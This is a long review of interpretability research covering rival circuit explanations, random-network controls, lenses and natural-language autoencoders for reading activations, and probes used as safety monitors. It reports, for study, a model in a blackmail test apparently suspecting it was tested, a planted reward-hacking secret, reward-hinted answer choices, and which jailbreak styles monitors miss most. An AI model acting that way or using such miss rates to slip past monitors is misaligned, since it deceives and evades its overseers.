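A stricter test starts with a proposed algorithm. Researchers specify which neurons hold each of its intermediate values, replace those neurons' values with ones from a run on a second input, and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Both explanations of the hand-built network fail this test. According to the first, when only the first input is on, copying in the OR value from a run with both inputs off should turn the output off. The output stays on because the "first only" neuron is still active. The second explanation fails in the same way when researchers change the "first only" neuron.

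The stricter test still doesn't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively and found 85 circuits that always gave the right output. Each circuit could be consistently read as a set of logic gates in more than 500 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total. A neuron can have several readings because researchers have to choose which activations count as "on". If a neuron outputs 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many of its two inputs are on, a cut-off between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and one between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate.

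The search that started from algorithms also failed to single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, and both matched the network with perfect interchange accuracy, in a total of 159 placements. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five in further experiments, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement.

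XOR has only four basic inputs, so researchers have few facts they can use to rule out explanations, whereas a language task can supply thousands of sentences. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions, which suggests that richer tasks help narrow them down. But a larger network also has more places to find a circuit. The last few layers of a classifier that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why, which seems fair.

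They also ask whether researchers need a unique explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same experimental predictions. Explanations of a network are less interchangeable, because two that place the same step in different neurons disagree about which neurons to edit. Researchers can use either one to predict the network's answers on familiar inputs, but a safety argument about unfamiliar inputs may depend on which is right.

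### When the translation does the work

Many researchers match a step of the algorithm to one or a few directions in a layer's activations, rather than to particular neurons as above. They train an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. They then swap one group of coordinates between runs, convert the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network.

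This approach is called causal abstraction. Researchers usually restrict the map to a linear function, which can rotate the activations but do little else, though the definition doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without the restriction, any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that every layer's activations preserve all the information in the input, and that for every possible answer, some setting of those activations produces it.

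If the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful map can carry out the algorithm itself. It can recover the input, compute the algorithm's intermediate value, and store that value in one of the new coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map can convert the coordinates into whatever activations lead to the required answer. The network has then supplied little more than the input and a way of producing the output.

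Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on the name-picking task, using sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. With a non-linear map, the proposed algorithm reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size, even though these could not do the task. With linear maps, interchange accuracy for the largest model rose during training, roughly in step with its ability to do the task.

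That pattern makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally. A linear map may miss a real mechanism because some information in networks is not linear, such as the days of the week, which can be arranged in a circle. But a more flexible map may show a mechanism that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have to choose the kind of map case by case.

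A useful check is to test the map on sentences containing names that did not appear in training. In one of their experiments, the non-linear map failed this check, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names and not a general way to find the algorithm's variable. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map learned from one set of examples will work on another. Testing on new sentences with familiar names is too easy, because the untrained models passed that test.

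### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and used a standard analysis that found "active" regions in its brain. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems. For instance, a probe trained on the activations of a language model with random weights could predict better than chance whether film reviews were positive or negative.

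In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of control on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent, then used that description to judge which marked words in a text had activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

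Text has a lot of structure, and a random network can preserve it. The word "Monday" enters the network as the same vector each time, so a dictionary can learn a latent for "Monday" even if the network has learned nothing. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance. The scores therefore measure real structure in the activations, but the network may not have learned that structure.

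In the trained models, though, latents in later layers tended to respond to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while latents from the random models mostly responded to one word or a few. The gap in description scores was also wider for small models. Heap and colleagues showed that a high average score is poor evidence that dictionaries from trained models contain learned computations, but they did not show that these dictionaries contain nothing of interest.

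*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested dictionaries trained on real language models with some of their components held at or near random starting values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing facts. In one version, each direction in the dictionary could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random start stayed at 0.8 or higher. A direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to its start. Even so, the results are a serious problem for these measures, because a severe restriction on what the dictionary could learn barely changed the scores.

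### Results that change with the settings

Researchers can also get different circuits from the same trained network by making different reasonable choices. In activation patching, the result depends on which second prompt they choose. Adding random noise to the activations can push the network into states it never normally reaches, making parts seem important only because they react to the noise.

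How important a part seems also depends on what researchers measure. Suppose a part raises the gap between the right name's score and the wrong one's from 5 to 10. That is a large effect on the scores, but if those are the only two options, the probability of the right name rises only from 99.3% to 99.995%. The part would seem almost useless to a researcher who measures probabilities. Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of measurement can reverse the ranking of the important parts.

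Two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks learn group operations, such as combining two ways of shuffling a set of objects. A third study found that each was partly right and that their methods had made the results impossible to compare directly. Peer reviewers had not caught the conflict, presumably because each study was convincing on its own.

### How far interventions support circuit tracing

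Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in March 2025 and used in the Dallas study, gives much richer explanations than a list of attention heads. It uses a stand-in model whose error terms and copied attention patterns ensure that it always gives the same answer as the original on the prompt being studied. This agreement is therefore no evidence that the diagram is right. That evidence has to come from interventions in the original model.

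Besides the swap from Texas to California, Lindsey and colleagues tested a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude 3.5 Haiku began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and when they added "green" instead, it ended in "green". If the model chose the last word only when it got there, the rest of the line would probably not have changed to fit the new ending.

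These interventions are better evidence than perfect interchange accuracy with a flexible map, because their results could easily have contradicted the diagram. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to produce the right answers after a swap, whereas Anthropic's researchers trained their dictionary to reproduce the model's internal computations and tested the swaps afterwards.

But they confirm only some of the diagram's links. Another person might have grouped the latents differently. The error terms contain computation that nobody has explained, and because the attention patterns are copied from the model, the diagram doesn't show why the model moved information from one word to another. The method gave insight on only about a quarter of prompts, and those successes reveal little about how often the model uses the same mechanisms on other prompts.

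### Is there one true explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a philosophical reason to think that there is a definite explanation to find. They call an idealised description of how a network computes an answer from the structures it has learned the network's "ur-explanation". A faithful explanation, in their sense, has to match it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a familiar defence of scientific realism, which holds that the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. They argue that because neural networks make accurate predictions about new data, their internal structures probably correspond to real structures in the world. The same reasoning, they say, applies to the researcher's explanation, which probably comes close to the ur-explanation if it correctly predicts the activations at every layer and interventions confirm its account of what those activations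 represent. They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique.

A network's good predictions suggest that it contains some useful structure, but several descriptions might capture that structure equally well, so the predictions don't show that only one explanation is correct. The second step is also weaker than it looks, because an explanation's success is unsurprising when researchers could search through thousands of circuits or train a very flexible map. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do demand more than the tests that Sutter and colleagues defeated, since they require an explanation to predict the activations at every layer as well as the output after a swap. They think the account of modular addition in a small network may meet this standard, but admit that many other explanations do less well and that the statistical tests researchers use may be too weak.

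*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) disputes the idea that a network has one true decomposition. On this view, mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms, and the best level to describe depends on the researcher's purpose. A person can explain a car's motion by its engine or by the chemistry of its fuel, and both explanations can be true. This is a good reason not to insist on one level, but it doesn't solve the problem Méloux and colleagues found, because their rival explanations describe the same behaviour at the same level.

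A preference for simple explanations does not always settle which explanation is true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that two equally simple explanations can be mirror images of each other, in which case no general rule about simplicity can choose between them. Someone who believes in a single true algorithm still needs evidence that distinguishes it from its rivals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right amount of detail depends on what people want the explanation for. They also concede that the whole project rests on a conjecture, which they do not defend, that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour.

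### Known answers, controls and continuous review

Researchers can build toy networks with known algorithms by compiling a short program directly into a transformer's weights. Compiled weights don't look like trained ones, so other researchers train networks in a way that forces a chosen circuit to do the task. If an interpretability method fails on either kind of network, that is a strong warning about the method.

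Korznikov and colleagues did the same for dictionaries, using artificial data. They made 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 at a time, with some much more common than others. Four types of sparse autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, the best type recovered nearly all of them. The artificial data may not resemble a real model's activations, but the results show that a dictionary can reconstruct data well even when most of its directions are wrong.

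The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, lets researchers compare methods using the same models, tasks, prompts and interventions. One part tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a model holds a particular intermediate value. In the second part, a linear alignment map trained for the purpose did best, while the latents of sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons. A high score doesn't show that an explanation is true, because a method can do well on the chosen interventions and badly on others.

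More recent work offers readable models as test cases. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a transformer in which few neurons are active at once. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 of the transformer's neurons and used them to classify text with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. Readable neurons make it easier to check a proposed circuit by hand, but the model's algorithm is still not known in advance. Given what Heap and colleagues found, such scores also need to be compared with those from an untrained model.

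Such controls can take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the whole analysis on networks that should not contain the claimed mechanism. Researchers can randomise all the weights or just one block of them, or shuffle the labels. If there were no real difference, the real network would score higher than all of 20 randomised copies only 1 time in 21, which is just under the usual 5% threshold. But an explanation can pass this test and still be wrong, so researchers should also compare it with serious rival explanations and report all that survive. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

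Lan and colleagues think the field also needs a better way to track such checks. In June 2026 they proposed continuous collaborative reviewing, which would run alongside peer review. Researchers would post failed replications, small corrections and partial results on a shared platform, where others could comment and add to them at any time. Much of this material is now in forum threads and private messages. The platform would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If one of these turned out to be wrong, the platform would warn readers about every claim that depended on it. Common lessons would become guidelines, such as trying several kinds of prompt when patching.

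One objection is that an explanation may not need auditing if it produces useful results, such as steering that changes a model's behaviour as intended. Lan and colleagues reply that people still have to define success and check that it holds outside the original test. Others may worry that fixed standards would discourage new methods or become a checklist that weak studies can pass. The proposal therefore keeps the guidelines minimal and open to revision, and treats them as one consideration among several. A larger, practical problem is that researchers get little credit for checking other people's work. The platform would record their contributions, but Lan and colleagues have not yet shown that enough people would use it. They also have no solution for the largest models, on which exhaustive checks would take too much computing power.

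## Can a model's internal states be put into words?

Tracing and checking a circuit takes a lot of work, and the result covers only one task. Several newer tools, most of them from late 2025 and 2026, translate a single activation directly into plain language. This makes internal evidence much easier to use, but mistakes become harder to spot because a fluent description of a model's internal state sounds convincing even when it is false.

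These tools descend from the logit lens of 2020, which applies a model's last conversion step at an earlier layer. This works only if the earlier layer stores information in the same format as the last one, which is roughly true near the end of a network but not near the beginning. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) called the logit lens useful but often brittle in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained so that the reading matches the model's final prediction. This close match can hide intermediate steps. On a prompt that required a model to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from about two-fifths of the way through the network, largely hiding the Mars step.

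### How the Jacobian lens produces a list of words

That comparison comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced an alternative called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which is meant to show what an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, across many texts.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Suppose an activation and the vector at the end of the network each have two entries. A tiny nudge to one entry of the activation changes each final entry by some multiple of the nudge, and the Jacobian lists all four multiples. These multiples vary from text to text. In one text, nudging an entry by 0.01 might raise the first final entry by 0.03 and the second by 0.01. In another, the same nudge might raise the first by 0.01 and lower the second by 0.01. The average multiples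 are 2 and 0, so averaging keeps the effect common to both texts and cancels the one that reversed with the context.

Gurnee and colleagues did this with 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. They averaged over every position in a passage, and over the effects on that position and all later ones, to get one matrix for each layer $\ell$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

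Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the vector at the end of the network at the same or a later position. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The norm step rescales the vector, multiplying by $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. The tokens with the highest scores make up the word list.

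Including later positions matters a lot. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's invitation, explains why using the name Michael Jordan. When a model reads the name, it retrieves "basketball" even though the text may never turn to sport. The word is unlikely to come next but quite likely to come up eventually. The reviewer notes that versions of the lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in the reviewed paper's tests.

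### What the J-space is said to be

Every token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a mixture of enough directions could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding together positive amounts of a few directions, usually at most 25. The nearest such mixture accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

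They argue that this small part acts as a "global workspace", a term from a theory of human consciousness for a limited store that many brain processes can read. They take no position on whether models have experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the J-space with the human global workspace. The two had discussed the J-space research with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while it was under way, and the paper on it changed partly in response to their queries.

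The best evidence for the J-space comes from experiments that change it. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations, the answer became "6". Across 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

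Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to compute the number. If the "spider" direction simply contained some "8", so that swapping the animals changed the answer directly, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

This still doesn't show that the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. To test that, Gurnee and colleagues found directions for the hidden steps without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space accounted for about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder worked on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers stopped the change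 from spreading into the J-space.

Other tasks bypass the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model handled a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that routine processing can happen without the J-space, and warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might also bypass it.

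The invited reviewer took the swaps as strong evidence that models have some kind of working memory, but was less impressed by the lens as a way of reading it. Concepts surely don't match vocabulary tokens one to one, so the lens will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there.

### How noisy the first version was

Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens produced mostly unreadable lists in the first third of the network. They could not tell whether these early layers held nothing the model could express in words or whether they held such content and the lens failed to read it.

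*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) gives good evidence that the lens was often at fault. Its developers reasoned that errors build up as the calculation works backwards through the layers, so they treated some of the non-linear steps as constants. In a prompt asking for the capital of the country where sushi originated, R-lens listed "Japan" at layer 2 on the word "sushi", while J-lens did not list it until layer 14. Removing the new directions from the activations also reduced accuracy more than removing the old ones in nearly every model tested, so the improvement was not only cosmetic. The advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models.

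This weakens the claim that the workspace begins a third of the way through, but Gurnee and colleagues also had evidence that did not depend on the lens. They fed a model blends of two country names. In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From about the depth where readable words appeared, it switched sharply to representing one country or the other. Something does seem to change at that depth, even if the earlier layers aren't empty.

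Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described a further correction, the J++ lens. The original lens gave every position in its sample equal weight, and some positions were noisy enough to corrupt the average. The new version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also includes the R-lens changes and filters out spurious words. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it found the hidden steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

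People should therefore be cautious about individual words in lists from the first version. An odd word may have been noise, and noise may have pushed a relevant word off the list. The swap results are more reliable, since a noisy direction is more likely to make a swap fail than to produce the predicted answer. People should also be cautious with the new version, because filtering makes a list look cleaner whether or not the remaining words are right. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

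How well the method works may also depend on the model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at ranking the correct answer in all 11 layers. That comparison is a little unfair, since the J-lens is not meant to predict the next token, but it also did worse on a task chosen to suit it. The replication used 30 passages and then 150, far fewer than 1,000. The small number of passages is probably not the whole explanation, because Gurnee and colleagues needed only 10 to beat the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5. Small, old models may have less of a workspace to read, which Gurnee and colleagues list as an open question.

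### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

A list of tokens can't express much. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, and the J-lens can register "blackmail" only as "black". Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce whole paragraphs instead.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two copies of the model. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of a word and writes up to about 500 tokens. Training adjusts the reconstructor directly to reduce the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations, and it rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small difference.

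The researchers score the result by comparing this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the NLA explains 70% of the variance. Their finished NLAs explained 60 to 80%.

This objective doesn't require readable text, so the two copies could develop a private code. In early experiments, the text in some runs became garbled while scores rose. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalized the verbalizer for straying too far from its starting point. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered text, so the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

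Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether descriptions contained facts that the activations should hold, such as a user's occupation when the text implied it. Scores improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score of the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. They point out that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all these tests. The tests show that training makes NLAs more informative, but they don't show that anyone needs an NLA to learn these facts.

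### Interpreters that answer questions

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. It learns from cases where the answer is already known. In one example, a user has told the model to bring up a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle receives an activation from later in the conversation and learns to answer that the assistant will present such a paradox. Researchers test oracles on new kinds of questions with known answers.

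Investigators can ask an oracle about exactly what they want to know, but the question gives the oracle a hint. If they ask whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle could guess the answer from the wording. For some oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, rephrasing a question shifted scores by as much as 10%. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. These oracles were trained on one narrow set of questions, so better-trained ones may be more reliable.

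Steinhardt's proposal for trained interpretability assistants builds on predictive concept decoders, which answer questions from a short list of concepts instead of the whole activation. The system first learns to predict how ordinary text continues, then trains on questions with known answers. Researchers can check whether each concept's label fits the texts that activate it, but the system can still draw a wrong conclusion from a correct list. They can separately test its answers on planted cases, such as a secret hint in a prompt.

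Introspection adapters describe a model's lasting habits rather than a passing state. Researchers fine-tune many copies of a model to each have a known habit, then train one small set of extra weights that makes every copy describe its own. The main test is whether the adapter also works on copies with habits or training methods that were not used to train it. Such tests should include ordinary copies with no planted habit, because an adapter that always reports a habit would otherwise appear to work very well.

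### A report, a guess or an invention?

In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, an NLA's output described the situation as one that "feels like a constructed scenario". The model's own written reasoning never mentioned this suspicion. The NLA may have reported a suspicion that the model represented. It may instead have guessed, since an activation carries a lot of information about the preceding text, and an interpreter that recognises a typical safety test can infer how a model would probably interpret it. The NLA may also have made the sentence up.

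Guessing is a particular worry because the verbalizer starts NLA training by imitating guesses. Opus 4.5 wrote the initial summaries when asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and it saw only the passage. Later training should favour whatever helps to rebuild the activation, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the summaries introduced unknown biases.

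Made-up claims are easiest to catch when they are about the text, which anyone can check. NLAs often make false claims about the text, and more training did not make them less frequent. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to show whether a particular claim was true. These patterns may not hold for claims about a model's thoughts, which nobody can check against the text.

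False alarms from the J-lens have had less study. A commenter on the invited review used it on a small open model to detect whether the model was silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word counts. Its lead was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. On controls with nothing to find, the lens scored 0.591, which the commenter counted as chance. But if guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, the reported range of 0.532 to 0.659 is slightly above chance.

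To distinguish a report from a guess, researchers need to change the model's state without giving the interpreter new clues in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest to this when they steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from the idea that it was being tested. The NLA's descriptions mentioned testing more often when they steered towards the idea and less often when they steered away from it. This is good evidence that the NLA responds to the activation, although a vector added on purpose may be easier to read than a faint representation the model forms without steering. They also rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and mentions of testing generally fell. This is weaker evidence, because an interpreter that was good at guessing from the text would also have mentioned testing less often.

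In the blackmail test, the NLA also missed some cases where Opus 4.6 had written that it was being tested. The researchers had sampled only 50 words from each long response, which could explain some of the misses, but even descriptions taken right beside the written suspicion failed to mention it. Descriptions that don't mention suspicion are therefore poor evidence that a model suspects nothing.

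Another test is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The researchers took a description of Opus 4.6 planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit", changed the rabbit to a mouse, and rebuilt activations from both versions. Adding the difference to the model's activations changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the model chose even numbers because its instructions hinted at a reward for them. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. The researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service, so that experiment is fragile. Both results show that the reconstructor can translate words into directions that affect the model. They are weaker evidence that the original description was true, since steering can also introduce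 an idea that was not there before.

Planting a secret in a model gives researchers a known answer to check an NLA's text against, but the NLA's own weights may also contain the secret. In the investigation where AI agents with an NLA beat the baselines, the secret was that the model exploited flaws in the system that scored its answers. The NLA revealed this although its training data contained nothing about the flaws. But both halves of the NLA had started as copies of that model, so the verbalizer could have drawn the secret from its own weights instead of the activation. An NLA built from the same model but trained on a later layer did not mention the scoring system, which counts against this explanation, although it did mention some of the resulting habits. A more direct control would be to give the original NLA activations from an ordinary model and see whether it still mentioned the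 secret.

The most basic objection to NLAs is that nobody can trace an NLA's sentence to the part of the activation that produced it. The verbalizer that writes the sentence is itself a large language model, as hard to understand as the one it describes. With the J-lens, by contrast, each word's score comes from a known direction, which researchers can remove or swap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in NLAs and recommend using them to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test those hypotheses. Anthropic used NLAs this way when it investigated odd behaviour before releasing Opus 4.6.

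Gurnee and colleagues tried a compromise, the oracle lens, which produces short phrases but must rebuild the activation as a simple sum of directions fixed in advance. They suspect that it invents less than an NLA because the reconstructor cannot adapt to the verbalizer's mistakes, but they did not measure this. The oracle lens captures much less of the activation than an NLA does.

Some information may be impossible for any of these tools to put into words. A model trained to misbehave when it sees a secret trigger may be unable to name the trigger, even when other internal methods can detect it. Computation is a more immediate limit for NLAs, which write about 500 tokens for every activation and so are impractical for reading every word of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The J-lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so a developer could run it on far more of a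 model's traffic and use NLAs only on the cases it flags.

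## Do internal methods beat simpler ones at monitoring and steering?

Google DeepMind has already put internal monitoring into public versions of Gemini. The monitors are plain probes. Their main advantage is that they use a tiny fraction of the compute that a language model needs to read the same text, and a good probe is almost as accurate. Sparse autoencoders have usually done worse than probes at the same job. Simpler methods are harder to beat at steering, because a developer can often change a model's behaviour just by prompting it.

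### What a fair comparison needs

An internal method and the simpler method it is compared with should get the same task, the same labelled examples and roughly the same amount of computing and tuning. The simpler method should also be one that developers would use in practice. For monitoring, this is usually a second language model that reads the transcript, and for steering it is a carefully written prompt or some fine-tuning. If researchers spend weeks on a probe and five minutes on the prompt it is compared with, the result mostly reflects the difference in effort.

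A new method can also appear to beat a baseline only because the researcher tried more versions of it. If a researcher trains 50 versions and reports whichever does best on the test data, luck alone will tend to lift that version above a baseline tried once. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) guard against this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with a "quiver of arrows", a set of methods from which they pick the one that does best on validation data. They then score that method on separate test data, and count a new method as useful only if adding it to the quiver raises the test score.

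### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Kantamneni and colleagues applied this test to 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page. The baseline was five standard kinds of classifier, each trained directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. They then added a classifier that used only the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. With plenty of balanced data, the engineer would have picked the latent-based classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it as an option slightly lowered the average test score.

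The researchers had expected latents to help more when data was poor, since a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts is less able to fit chance patterns in the training set. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and mislabeled up to half the examples. The latents gave no meaningful average gain in any of these conditions. They also often did worse when the test text differed from the training text, such as when it was in another language.

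In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a parallel study on one task that matters to developers, detecting harmful requests even when a jailbreak disguises them. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes had never seen. The test set also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capitals.

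Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. A linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not even fit the training data. A combination of about 20 latents could, but it lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

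Part of the problem is that dictionaries discard relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score on unfamiliar prompts dropped by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the chat-trained dictionary.

The dictionaries did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. A latent for question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this flaw before training any probes, so the linear probe benefited from the dictionary too. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that people could discover similar flaws without a dictionary, by looking at the ordinary texts that a linear probe scores highest.

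One critic objected that these experiments tested a broader idea, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts. If that idea is wrong, even a perfect dictionary would have done worse. Smith and colleagues accept that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. In that case, flaws in the dictionaries would explain only part of their poor results, but a developer who already knows what to look for would still choose the linear probe. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* accepts that a future form of sparse autoencoder might do better.

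### Probes in deployed systems

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed error rates. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with Gemini models that classified the same requests by reading them. They used one probe, which I call the main probe below, in most of their later experiments. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve code, designed another probe.

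| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks spread over several turns missed | Attacks inside very long prompts missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Main probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 0.1% | 9.7% | 32.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% |
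| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 47.6% |

The main probe matched Flash on short attacks and beat it on very long prompts, but missed about twice as many of the attacks that unfold over several turns or are hidden in a story. Kramár and colleagues combine all the errors into one score, in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack. By their own figures, Flash did slightly better than one of their probes, with an error of 2.04% against 2.50%, although they write that this probe outperformed every language model. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because they use activations that Gemini has already computed.

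The simple linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages its score over every token. If 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 each score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is about 0.001. Using the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution, but the longer the prompt, the more likely it is that some harmless token scores highly by chance. One probe of that type wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The main probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages, which cut the false alarm rate to 1.2%.

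Anthropic's results are similar. *Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026)* compares a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 with a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers set each monitor to refuse only 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. At that setting, the probe resisted attacks almost as well as the classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

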